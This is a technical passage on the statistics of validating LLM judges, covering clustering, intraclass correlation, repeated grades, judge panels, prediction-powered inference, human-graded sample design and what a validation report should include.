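| Coherence of a summary | 250 | 19 | −18.1 | 2.6 | Yes |
| Truth of a statement | 250 | 24 | −5.7 | 1.2 | Yes |
| Better response | 130 | 20 | −4.5 | 1.2 | No |
| More relevant passage | 250 | 24 | −3.4 | 1.0 | No |

Much of the large effect for coherence comes from its five-point scale, which gives a judge more ways to change its answer. When Bellibatlu and colleagues grouped the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low, the effect shrank to −7.4 points, near the effect for true-or-false statements.

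The last two columns of the table account for the 25 judges coming from only eight vendors, one of which supplied seven of them. Models from one company share training data and methods, so they may share a sensitivity to wording. If the judges were independent, the standard errors would be smaller by a factor of 1.37 to 1.63, and all four tasks would show an effect clearly worse than −2 points. With clustering by vendor, only two do. The design effect is between 1.9 and 2.7, so 24 judges are worth about 9 to 13 independent ones. All four effects still differ significantly from zero, but that is a weak finding, because the expected effect is negative whenever wording matters at all. Bellibatlu and colleagues also chose the two-point threshold after seeing results from the first judge.

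An earlier version of the study, which lacked this correction, concluded that the task mattered more than the choice of judge. Its three judges came from one vendor and behaved alike. With 25 judges, the task and the choice of judge matter about equally, and the authors withdrew the claim.

The items also cluster, since the 250 relevance items come from only 50 search topics and the 250 coherence items from 92 source documents. When Bellibatlu and colleagues resampled whole source records instead of items, no interval widened by more than 0.2 percentage points. This is probably because the outcome compares two answers to the same item, so the difficulty shared by items from one record largely cancels out. That difficulty does not cancel out in agreement with humans, so the result does not justify ignoring clustering by document when measuring agreement.

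Resampling records also keeps the set of judges fixed. The resulting interval for relevance, −4.6 to −3.0 points, easily excludes −2, which the analysis by vendor could not rule out. A two-way variance covering both records and vendors, even without subtracting the overlap, would raise the standard error for relevance only from 1.0 to about 1.1 points, so the number of vendors is the main limit on what the study can show. None of the judges came from OpenAI, and nobody independently checked that the paired wordings call for the same judgement.

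The study measures whether a judge's answers are stable, so a judge that is always wrong in the same way would get a perfect score. Its results still limit how much rewording can change agreement with humans. On a true-or-false item, a changed answer turns a match with the human label into a mismatch, or the reverse. Rewording changed between 2% and 21% of answers on that task, depending on the judge and counting unreadable answers as changes, so agreement could move by up to that many percentage points, or not at all if the gains and losses balanced. An interval calculated from one wording does not include this variation, however many prompts the team grades.

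## Counting repeated grades and several judges as evidence

A team that doesn't trust a single grade can ask the judge for ten grades, or ask several judges, and use the average or majority grade. But the extra grades are all for the same responses, and a judge that misgrades a response once will often misgrade it again.

The cluster is now a single response with several grades, so the formula for effective sample size becomes:

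effective number of grades = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ICC)

Here n is the number of grades per response. The ICC is the correlation between two grades of the same response, calculated among responses with the same true label. As with responses to one prompt, the limit is 1 / ICC.

The true label matters because a judge's grades of the same response correlate if the judge can tell correct responses from incorrect ones. Suppose half of the responses are correct, and a judge passes correct responses with probability 0.9 and incorrect ones with probability 0.1, with each grade independent of the others. Across all the responses, two grades of one response have a correlation of 0.64, entirely for this reason. Among the correct responses alone, the correlation is zero. Ten grades from this judge should therefore count as ten independent grades, but a calculation using 0.64 would count them as 1.5.

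### Ten grades from one judge

Zhang and Martinez, in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured this correlation for seven open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The models judged whether responses to reasoning questions were correct, and human annotators had already labelled those responses. Each model graded 250 responses ten times under each of three judge instructions, for a total of 52,500 grades. In a balanced set of 150 responses, about half were correct and each answered a different question, so there was no clustering by prompt.

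On the balanced set, the ICC was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten grades were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. The table shows the results for one of the three instructions. The last two columns are extrapolated from ten grades. The error rate is the average of the rates for correct and incorrect responses.

| Judge | Error rate | ICC | Worth of 10 grades | Worth of 20 grades | Limit (1 / ICC) |
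|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 22.0% | 0.503 | 1.81 | 1.89 | 1.99 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.9% | 0.711 | 1.35 | 1.38 | 1.41 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6.6% | 0.717 | 1.34 | 1.37 | 1.39 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.5% | 0.804 | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.5% | 0.812 | 1.20 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| gemma-4-26B | 4.7% | 0.878 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.14 |
| gemma-3-1b | 45.4% | 0.885 | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.13 |

The ICC has no clear relation to accuracy. The two Gemma models have the highest values, yet one was wrong on nearly half of the responses and the other on about one in twenty. Some correlations were lower on the other 100 responses, which were harder, but even there any number of grades would be worth at most 3.13 independent ones.

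Repeated grading would therefore do little for the example of 400 responses to 100 prompts. With one grade per response and an ICC of 0.3 between responses to the same prompt, the effective sample size was 211. Suppose the team collects ten grades per response, and the agreement indicators for two grades of the same response correlate at 0.8. Each of the 4,000 grades shares its response with nine other grades, and its prompt but not its response with another 30. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.8 + 30 × 0.3 = 17.2, so the effective sample size is 4,000 / 17.2 ≈ 233, equivalent to adding 22 independent comparisons.

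The models' own difficulty ratings are not much help in finding the responses the models persistently misgrade. The ratings Zhang and Martinez collected under one of the instructions accounted for at most 35% of the excess variance. Some of the correlation may also come from mistakes in the human labels. Zhang and Martinez noticed some doubtful labels but did not audit them.

Repetition can help less consistent judges more. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three judges three times each on SummaC, a benchmark where the judge decides whether a summary is consistent with its source. They measured each judge's agreement with itself using Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, allows for chance agreement. The last column below gives the accuracy that a majority vote of three runs would reach if the runs erred independently and equally often on both labels. This is 3a²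 − 2a³, where a is the accuracy of one run.

| Judge | Self-agreement | One run | Majority of three | Majority if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.33 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 78.1% |
| Qwen3 | 0.79 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 89.0% |

Llama achieved about half the gain that independent runs would bring, and Qwen about an eighth. With random sampling turned off, the judges scored 0.2 to 0.7 points lower than in a typical single run. Differences that small could easily be noise, although Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that removing the randomness hurts performance.

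A high reliability ICC for repeated grades can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro graded 20 solutions to a spaceflight problem five times each. The reliability ICC was 0.748 for a single grade and 0.937 for the average of five, which the paper presents as evidence of a robust metric. The second figure follows from the first, since 5 × 0.748 / (1 + 4 × 0.748) = 0.937. For estimating the average score of such solutions, however, five grades of each solution provide only as much information as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.748) = 1.25 independent grades.

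### Estimating error rates without human labels

Some researchers use repeated grades to estimate a judge's error rates when they have no human labels. They fit a latent class model, which treats the true label of each response as unknown. If the judge is fairly accurate and its errors are independent, correct responses get mostly passes and incorrect ones mostly fails, so researchers can estimate the error rates from how often grades differ from the majority. The standard model assumes this independence, with the number of passes following one binomial distribution for correct responses and another for incorrect ones. But if the judge repeats its errors, many misgraded responses get the same wrong grade every time. The model then treats those grades as correct and underestimates the error rates.

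Zhang and Martinez replace it with a beta-binomial model, in which every response has its own probability of passing. For incorrect responses, these probabilities follow a beta distribution:

probability of passing ~ Beta(f × s, (1 − f) × s), with s = (1 − ICC) / ICC

Here f is the false pass rate, the average probability that an incorrect response passes. For correct responses, one minus the false fail rate replaces f. A high ICC makes s small, which pushes each response's pass probability towards 0 or 1. If the false pass rate is 15%, the chance that an incorrect response passes ten times in a row is about one in 170 million under the binomial model, but 2.3% under the beta-binomial model with an ICC of 0.5.

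The new model has four unknowns: the share of correct responses, the two error rates and the ICC. The data are the proportions of responses with no passes, one pass, two passes and so on. Three grades per response give four proportions, but they add up to 1, so they supply only three equations. Four grades supply four equations, which can still have two solutions. For example, both rows below predict the same distribution of passes from four grades:

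| Share of correct responses | False pass rate | False fail rate | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | 10% | 0.50 |
| 25% | 38% | 5% | 0.71 |

Zhang and Martinez prove that five grades are enough for almost all values of the unknowns. The proof assumes that the judge passes correct responses more often than incorrect ones. Without that assumption, swapping the two labels would fit the data equally well.

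They then compared each model's 95% intervals with the error rates calculated from human labels, in 42 combinations of judge, instruction and data set. None of the 42 binomial intervals for the false pass rate contained the human-label rate. On the balanced set, the beta-binomial intervals contained it in 19 of 21 cases, but they were 53 percentage points wide on average, so they ruled out very little. On the harder set, they contained it in 12 of 21. In seven of the other nine cases, the judge passed incorrect responses more often than correct ones.

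The beta-binomial model also remains biased when the ICC is high. In simulations with 250 responses and ten grades each, the two error rates added up to 25 percentage points:

| ICC | Binomial: average error, points | Binomial: coverage | Beta-binomial: average error, points | Beta-binomial: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 | 96% | −0.2 | 96% |
| 0.25 | −2.1 | 59% | +0.4 | 95% |
| 0.50 | −8.7 | 1% | −1.6 | 88% |
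| 0.75 | −16.8 | 0% | −10.0 | 56% |
| 0.90 | −21.7 | 0% | −18.7 | 36% |

Twenty grades per response did no better than ten. Six of the seven judges in the earlier table have an ICC above 0.7, a range in which even the better model fails to account for much of the error. A validation team that has human grades can avoid the problem by calculating the error rates directly.

### Nine judges and about two votes

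The usual argument for a panel is that judges from different companies might make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven families. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair had labels from 100 people, and a judge's answer counted as an error if it differed from the most common human label.

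The errors of the nine judges had an average pairwise correlation of 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. With the same correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. The equivalent number was 2.35 and 2.48 on two similar data sets, and 1.99 on a test where the judges chose the better of two chatbot responses. Rewording the judge instruction hardly changed the result.

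Kohli also simulated a panel whose judges voted independently but made the same kinds of error as the real ones, at the same rates. The simulation allowed for higher error rates on pairs that divided the human annotators. The simulated panel's majority vote was right on about 94% of the pairs, compared with 72.0% for the real panel. On 51 pairs, all nine real judges were wrong, whereas independent voting would produce fewer than one such pair.

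Kohli simulated human panels on the three sentence data sets by drawing ten labels for each pair from the pooled human answers, without following individual annotators from one pair to the next. Kohli reports effective sizes of 5.8, 4.8 and 4.0 for these panels, and suggests that the shortage of independent votes is specific to LLMs. The draws for a given pair are independent, yet ten of them count as only four to six votes, because some pairs are harder than others for everyone. This variation in difficulty lowers the effective vote count even when nobody shares a bias.

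### Several instructions for each model

A panel can also include the same model more than once. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) built 21 judge configurations by pairing each of seven models with three judge instructions. For each of 12,726 product listings, the judges decided whether the text supported a stated attribute, such as the product's colour.

The errors of two configurations had a correlation of 0.53 if they used the same model and 0.34 if they used different ones. Of the 210 possible pairs, 21 share a model and 189 do not:

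average correlation = (21 × 0.53 + 189 × 0.34) / 210 = 0.36

effective number of judges = 21 / (1 + 20 × 0.36) ≈ 2.6

The average is close to 0.34 because nine pairs in ten combine different models. Seven models with one instruction each would be worth 7 / (1 + 6 × 0.34) = 2.3 votes, so the other 14 configurations add only about a quarter of a vote. Three models with one instruction each were also more accurate, on average, than one model with three instructions (91.8% of listings right, compared with 89.9%).

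Kohli found a much smaller family effect, with correlations of about 0.44 within families and 0.39 across them. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. The two studies define a family differently. Kohli's same-family pairs are different models from one company, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, whereas Scarinci and colleagues' pairs are the same model given two different instructions.

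### What an effective vote count measures

The formula describes the variance of an average. If all judges have the same error rate, the average of Kohli's nine error indicators varies as much as the average of 2.18 independent ones. The accuracy of a majority vote instead depends on how often more than half of the judges are wrong. Two constructed panels of nine judges show how much these two measures can differ. In both panels, the judges vote independently on each response, so all the correlation comes from shared difficulty.

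| | Many hard responses | A few misleading responses |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate of each judge | 5% on half of the responses, 45% on the other half | 100% on one response in 15, 19.6% on the rest |
| Average error rate | 25% | 25% |
| Error correlation | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Effective votes | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Error rate of the majority | 18.9% | 8.3% |

Three independent judges with the same average error rate would have a majority error rate of 15.6%, which matches neither panel's rate. Voting removes errors that only a minority of the judges make. It helps little on responses where each judge is wrong about half the time, but it removes almost all the scattered errors in the second panel.

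Kohli grouped the sentence pairs by how much the human annotators disagreed, to try to separate shared difficulty from other causes. Difficulty measured this way explained only 7% of the gap between independent and actual voting in the main data set, or 13.5% with finer groups. However, human disagreement shows what is hard for people, and some pairs may be hard only for language models. For example, the nine judges labelled pairs as contradictions too often. *CARE* (2026) proposes a way of combining judges that models such shared influences, including a response's length or formality, instead of assuming independent errors.

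The cause of the correlation makes no difference to the variance of an average. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examines models that make rough numerical estimates. After the researchers subtracted the average error for each question and run, the errors of repeated answers were almost uncorrelated (−0.01 to 0.03). But combining more answers does not remove the average error on a question, and different models share much of that error. The correlation between two models' average errors was 0.83, or between 0.60 and 0.69 on measures less affected by extreme values.

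The number of effective votes also depends on what the panel has to estimate. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) gave Kohli's three sentence tasks to 32 mostly newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. By the same formula, the panel was worth 1.97 to 2.23 votes, no more than Kohli's nine judges were. They also compared the panel's mix of answers with the full distribution of human labels. The mix was as accurate as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly drawn human labels per item, and its errors were as varied as those of 4.2 to 6.5 labels. They warn that none of these figures limits the error of a majority vote.

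### When the best judge beats the panel

Kohli's panel did no better than its best member, apart from a negligible lead on one data set, but the panel of Scarinci and colleagues beat every individual judge.

| Study | Task | Best judge | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| Kohli | Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 84.2% | 77.7% |
| Kohli | Better explanation (AlphaNLI) | 91.2% | 88.7% |
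| Kohli | Better response (RewardBench) | 95.5% | 92.7% |
| Scarinci and colleagues | Product listings | 92.1% | 95.2% |

The effective vote counts, 2.0 to 2.5 for Kohli's panel and 2.6 for the other, are too similar to explain the difference. One likely cause is the reference labels. On the three sentence tasks, Kohli's labels came from people alone. Scarinci and colleagues started with the label their data generator had assigned to each listing and accepted it without review if the panel's majority agreed with it. This covered 11,310 listings, or 88.9%, and the panel is right on all of them by definition. An expert decided the other 1,416, and the panel was right on 786 of them, or 56%. The reported agreement is therefore (11,310 + 786) / 12,726 = 95.0%. The 95.2% in the table comes from a separate recalculation.

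An audit of 400 accepted labels implies that about 2.4% of all accepted labels are wrong, which would reduce the panel's accuracy to about 93%. The panel would keep its 3.1-point lead over the best judge if that judge made the same mistakes on the mislabelled listings, but would trail by about a point if the judge graded them all correctly. A second annotator found fewer errors in the same 400 labels, and using that count would make the correction smaller.

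The tasks also differ in how often most of the judges are wrong together. On the MNLI pairs, the average judge was right 67.5% of the time, and voting removed only about 14% of its errors. On the product listings, voting raised accuracy from the average judge's 88.0% to 95.2%, removing 60% of the errors, although the reference labels inflate that figure. Many of the MNLI pairs have no clear answer, whereas a product description often states the colour outright. At least 80% of the human annotators agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 MNLI pairs.

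Equal votes also let several weaker judges overrule a strong one, which probably explains the 6.5-point loss on SNLI. Kohli tried giving accurate judges more weight and estimating their error rates from the votes, but these methods closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. A team needs human labels to find the best judge, and the top scorer among nine may lead partly by luck.

Choosing less similar judges may help more than adding judges. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced up to two members with individually weaker models. This raised the panel's accuracy by 0.7 to 2.7 points. They chose and tested the panels on the same items, so the gain on new items would probably be smaller.

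A team that will use only a panel's majority grade can treat the panel as a single judge, with one agreement indicator per response, and calculate the interval accordingly.

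## Choosing the human-graded sample and reporting the result

Repeated grades and extra judges add little information about how well a judge agrees with humans, so a validation team's main decision is how to spend its budget for human grades.

### Prompts or responses

Suppose a team can pay for 400 human grades and expects 80% agreement with an ICC of 0.3.

| Prompts | Responses per prompt | Design effect | Standard error | Pairs of responses to the same prompt |
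|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.020 | 0 |
| 100 | 4 | 1.9 | 0.028 | 600 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.7 | 0.052 | 3,800 |

One response per prompt gives the most precise agreement figure. With only 20 prompts, even an unlimited number of responses would leave a standard error of 0.049.

Broska and Howes (2026), in *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference*, found a similar effect in Japanese television news. They estimated how often the prime minister was on screen, using 67,062 frames from 2,266 broadcasts. Frames from the same broadcast had an ICC of 0.71. With human labels for about 5% of the frames, their typical error was 0.9 percentage points when they picked frames at random from all broadcasts and 3.2 points when they labelled whole broadcasts.

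A new prompt usually costs more than another response, because the grader has to read the task and perhaps look up the correct answer. If each prompt costs P to set up and each response costs R to grade, a standard result from survey sampling gives the most efficient cluster size:

responses per prompt = √[(P / R) × (1 − ICC) / ICC]

If setting up a prompt takes ten minutes and grading a response takes five, the best number of responses to grade per prompt is about two at an ICC of 0.3 and six at an ICC of 0.05. Being slightly off the best number makes little difference. With 50 hours of grading and an ICC of 0.3, the standard error is 0.026 with two responses per prompt and 0.028 with either one or four.

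Some prompts still need several graded responses, because the team cannot estimate the ICC or within-prompt agreement from one response per prompt. A compromise is to grade one response to each of 200 prompts and four responses to each of another 50. The standard error of the agreement rate is then 0.024, and an estimated ICC of 0.3 would have a 95% interval of roughly 0.16 to 0.46. The team should choose the 50 prompts at random. If it chose the hardest ones, agreement would vary with the number of responses per prompt.

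Measuring within-prompt agreement takes many pairs of responses, because only pairs with different human grades are informative. The expected share of such pairs is 2 × p × (1 − p) × (1 − ICC of the human grades), where p is the human's pass rate. If p is 75% and the human grades have an ICC of 0.5, about 19% of pairs qualify. The 50 prompts with four responses each contain 300 pairs, of which only about 56 would be informative.

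### A validation planned with a design effect

Ping and colleagues planned their judge validation in this way. They wanted enough trials to show that the judge's average kappa with two human raters was above 0.60 if the true value was 0.80. Their calculation had four steps:

1. With independent trials and one rater, they would need 173. This matches a one-sided 5% test with 95% power.
2. As mentioned earlier, 48 trials per question and an assumed ICC of 0.05 give a design effect of 3.35.
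3. Averaging the kappas of two raters reduces the variance. They assumed a correlation of 0.5 between the raters, which gives a factor of (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75.
4. The number of trials needed is 173 × 3.35 × 0.75 ≈ 435. They graded 480, from ten questions.

The result depends heavily on the assumed ICC. At 0.2, the design effect is 10.4 and the plan requires about 1,350 trials. These would have to come from about 28 questions, because adding trials to the same ten would enlarge the clusters and raise the design effect. However many trials are run, ten questions provide the equivalent of at most 10 / ICC independent observations. The plan needs 173 × 0.75 ≈ 130, so ten questions would be too few if the ICC were above about 0.077.

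The judge did well enough that this probably doesn't change the conclusion. Its kappa was 0.866 against the labels the two raters agreed on after discussion, which corresponds to agreement on about 93% of trials. With a t multiplier for ten questions, the lower limit of the 95% interval would be about 0.77 at an ICC of 0.05 and 0.70 at an ICC of 0.2, both above 0.60.

Ping and colleagues correctly resampled whole questions to compute their intervals, but ten questions is a small number of clusters for any method. Among 86 trials in *Statistical analysis of publicly funded cluster randomised controlled trials*, the median number of clusters was 44 and the minimum was seven. Ping and colleagues also used a bias-corrected bootstrap (BCa), which can do badly in small samples. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) tested BCa on the difference in accuracy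 between two versions of a support-ticket classifier. With 20 tickets, the 95% intervals contained the true difference only 82% of the time.

Ping and colleagues selected trials so that the judge had classified about half of them as cases where the model gave in to the user. The judge put only 4.65% of all trials in that category, so a random sample of 480 would have contained only about 22 such cases. Balancing the sample was sensible, but kappa depends on how common each grade is, so the kappa of 0.866 does not describe agreement across all the trials.

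A kappa of 0.866 in a balanced sample of 480 implies about 32 disagreements. The table shows what they would mean for the full data, assuming the sample's error rates apply there too.

| Judge's verdict in the 32 disagreements | Kappa in the full data | Share of trials where the model gave in, by human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Always "gave in" | 0.93 | 4.0% |
| Half of each | 0.53 | 10.7% |
| Always "did not give in" | 0.38 | 17.4% |

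A team that balances its sample by the judge's verdict should publish the counts for each verdict. It can then weight those counts by each verdict's share of the full data.

### Supplementing human grades with judge grades

Human grades can also correct a rate that the judge has estimated. Prediction-powered inference is a general method for this. The judge grades every response, people grade a random subset, and the two sources are combined:

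corrected average = human average on the subset + weight × (judge average on the rest − judge average on the subset)

The weight is usually between 0 and 1, and the software sets it to minimise the variance. Suppose the human passes 75% of the 400 responses in the subset, and the judge passes 80% of the subset and 84% of the rest. With a weight of 0.5, the estimated human pass rate for all the responses is 75% + 0.5 × (84% − 80%) = 77%.

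This method makes estimates of pass rates and average grades more precise. It doesn't narrow the interval around percent agreement, because agreement can be checked only on items that have a human grade.

Arawjo's Python package, evalstats, applies prediction-powered inference to averages and to nine common hypothesis tests. The gain depends on the correlation between judge and human grades:

effective number of human grades = n / (1 − correlation² × (1 − n/N))

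In the first example in this reference, the judge and human grades have a correlation of 0.577, or 0.333 when squared. If the judge grades N = 4,000 responses and people grade n = 400 of them, 90% of the responses have no human grade. Combined with the judge's grades, the 400 human grades give about as much precision as 400 / (1 − 0.333 × 0.9) ≈ 571 human grades would alone.

Based on simulations, Arawjo recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4 between the judge's grades and the human grades. At that level, using the judge is like having about one and a half times as many human grades. Below 0.2, the judge adds too little to be worth using. Arawjo also recommends at least 30 human grades for each system or condition, and evalstats does not report corrected results with fewer than 15.

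The correction can still be necessary when agreement is high. Arawjo shows this with 860 essays on four topics by students learning English. Trained raters' scores did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47). A panel of six LLM judges had a weighted kappa of 0.66 with the raters on a random sample, yet its raw scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), mainly because the panel scored essays on one topic too high. After correction with 30 human-graded essays per topic, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31).

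In Arawjo's simulations with five-point ratings, the risk of such false findings was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90. This is probably because even a small bias towards one group looks significant when the judge has little random error.

### What clustering does to the gain

The formula for the effective number of human grades assumes independent responses. Broska and Howes extend prediction-powered inference to clustered data, including clusters where people have graded only some of the items. In their television data, intervals that ignored the clustering contained the true value in only 25% to 54% of simulations. With their correction, the intervals contained it in 93% to 95% of simulations in all but one setting.

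The next table applies their variance formula to the example with 4,000 judge grades and 400 human grades. Both sets of grades have an ICC of 0.3, and judge and human grades have a correlation of 0.577 both between and within prompts. The relevant ICCs are those of the grades, because the team is estimating an average grade.

| Responses graded by the judge | Responses graded by people | Effective number, human grades alone | Effective number with judge grades |
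|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 independent responses | Any 400 | 400 | 571 |
| Four for each of 1,000 prompts | 400 at random | 367 | 506 |
| Four for each of 1,000 prompts | All four for 100 prompts | 211 | 301 |
| 40 for each of 100 prompts | 400 at random | 184 | 214 |

The judge adds least in the last row. People have graded responses to nearly every prompt there, and most of the remaining uncertainty comes from which 100 prompts the team drew, which more grades for those prompts cannot reduce. The television data showed the same pattern. When people labelled whole broadcasts, the predictions halved the typical error as long as no more than 15% of broadcasts had labels. When the labels were spread over all broadcasts, the predictions reduced the error by 17% at most, and usually by 5% or less.

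A team can use the formula to compare designs before it pays for the grades, but it first needs a pilot in which some prompts have at least two human-graded responses. Broska and Howes warn that small pilots can give unstable forecasts, including negative variances. Their method also has no small-sample correction, and its coverage fell to 88% when people labelled about 113 whole broadcasts, which varied greatly in length.

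The choice of responses for human grading must not depend on the judge's grades. A team would have to weight a sample balanced by verdict, like Ping and colleagues', before using it this way.

### The ceiling on adding items

As mentioned earlier, adding prompts doesn't reduce a judge's particular leniency towards one system (the system × judge interaction), so it improves a comparison based on judge grades alone only up to a point. *Ask Which, Not How Good* gives the limit for a single judge:

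highest reliability = system variance / (system variance + system × judge variance)

Reliability here is the share of the variance in systems' average scores that comes from differences between the systems rather than from error. The study estimated these ceilings for up to 59 systems, each scored on a scale from 0 to 5.

| Set of questions | Ceiling with nine judges | Ceiling with six current judges |
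|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 |
| Questions selected to separate systems | 0.746 | 0.929 |

The second column leaves out three of the nine judges (a deliberately weak one, an older model and a duplicate), so it is a better guide to current practice. With the remaining six, only MT-Bench stays below 0.8, a common threshold for acceptable reliability. A team would need five of these judges to reach 0.8 with 30 MT-Bench questions.

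Changing how the judge grades can also raise the ceiling. On matched MT-Bench data, the ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798 when a generic judge instruction was replaced with the benchmark's own, which includes a ten-point scale and reference answers. When judges compared two responses, the ceiling was 0.986 (interval 0.934 to 1.000, from 11 systems). But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first, so a team would need to run each comparison in both orders.

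These ceilings measure consistency between judges, so they don't show whether the judges agree with people. They also don't apply to a comparison corrected with human grades. If people grade a random sample of each system's responses, the correction removes the judge's average leniency towards each system. The remaining error keeps falling as people grade responses to more prompts.

### Choosing a configuration

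Teams often try several judge configurations and report the agreement of the best one. If they use the same sample to choose the configuration and to measure its agreement, the reported figure will be too high on average, because the chosen configuration scored best partly by chance on those responses.

The table shows the expected excess when every configuration has a true agreement rate of 80%. It uses the correlations from the earlier example (0.30 within configurations, 0.20 between them and 0.70 for the same response) and assumes normally distributed errors.

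| Configurations tried | 400 prompts, one response each | 100 prompts, four each | 20 prompts, 20 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9 points | 1.3 points | 2.5 points |
| 10 | 1.7 points | 2.4 points | 4.6 points |
| 30 | 2.2 points | 3.2 points | 6.1 points |

The excess would be larger if the configurations graded different responses, because their sampling errors would be less correlated. Clustering increases the excess because a configuration that suits a particular prompt gains agreement on several responses at once.

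To avoid this bias, the team can choose the configuration on one set of prompts and measure its agreement on another. The split has to keep all responses to a prompt together. Suppose the team instead puts two of the four responses to each of 100 prompts in each half, and tries ten configurations. The winner's measured agreement will be about 2.8 points too high in the half used for choosing and still about 1.4 points too high in the other half, because both halves contain the prompts that suited it. If several prompts share a source document, all of them should go into the same half.

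Holding out prompts makes the final estimate less precise. If the team uses 30 of its 100 prompts to choose a configuration, the standard error is 3.3 points on the other 70, compared with 2.8 on all 100. The team must also not change the judge instruction after seeing the held-out results. Arawjo points out that even informal changes, such as looking through the disagreements and adjusting the instruction, fit the judge to the sample.

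### An example report

The following report describes a fictional validation of a judge that grades a company's chatbot.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Judge configuration | Model name and dated version, full judge instruction, pass-or-fail scale, temperature 0 |
| Prompts | 100, drawn at random from one month of user questions |
| Responses per prompt | Four, all from the deployed chatbot |
| Cluster | Prompt; no two prompts share a source document |
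| Human grades | Two graders, who agreed on 88% of responses; a third settled the rest |
| Counts | Both pass 248, only the human passes 32, only the judge passes 48, both fail 72 |
| Pooled agreement | 80%, with a 95% interval of 74.5% to 85.5% clustered by prompt |
| Kappa | 0.50 (0.38 to 0.63, from resampling prompts) |
| Within-prompt agreement | Of 126 pairs with different human grades, the judge gave the same order in 69 (55%), tied 49 and reversed 8 |
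| ICC of agreement | 0.30 (0.20 to 0.41), by analysis of variance; the plan assumed 0.20 |
| Design effect and effective sample size | 1.9 and 211 |
| Configurations tried | Ten, on 50 other prompts, where the chosen one had 84% agreement |

The within-prompt result shows that the judge would often fail to tell a good response from a bad one, which is not visible in the 80% figure. The squared correlation between the judge's grades and the human grades is about 0.26, so by Arawjo's thresholds, adding the judge's grades to the human grades would improve the estimate of the chatbot's pass rate only a little.

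The report states the cluster because it is easy to get wrong. In an earlier analysis, Bellibatlu and colleagues inferred the source records from the items' names and treated 250 true-or-false statements as coming from 250 records, when they came from 125. The interval they had labelled as clustered by source was therefore clustered only by item.

Most of these entries have counterparts in CONSORT, the reporting standard for randomised trials. According to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, the CONSORT extension for cluster trials calls for researchers to report the ICC and the number and size of the clusters. The items proposed in *The quality of reporting in cluster randomised crossover trials* include how the analysis allowed for clustering. Li and colleagues note that the extension for stepped wedge trials also recommends reporting ICC estimates, to help researchers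 plan future trials.

An ICC is hard to reuse without context. *Appropriate statistical methods for analysing partially nested randomised controlled trials* recommends describing the data set, how the researchers calculated the ICC and how precise it is. For a judge, the description should also include the agreement rate, the type of prompts and the judge configuration, since the ICC can change with any of them. Trial reports have nothing closely comparable to the number of judge configurations tried, because a trial normally fixes its treatments before it starts.

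Trial researchers often leave out the ICC despite the standard. *Inadequate reporting of sample size calculations in cluster randomised trials* found that 52% of 166 trials reported an ICC or a similar measure, and only 12% reported both the assumed and observed values. Reporting both lets readers see how well the plan worked. In the example, the assumed ICC of 0.20 implied a design effect of 1.6, but the standard error turned out about 9% larger than planned.
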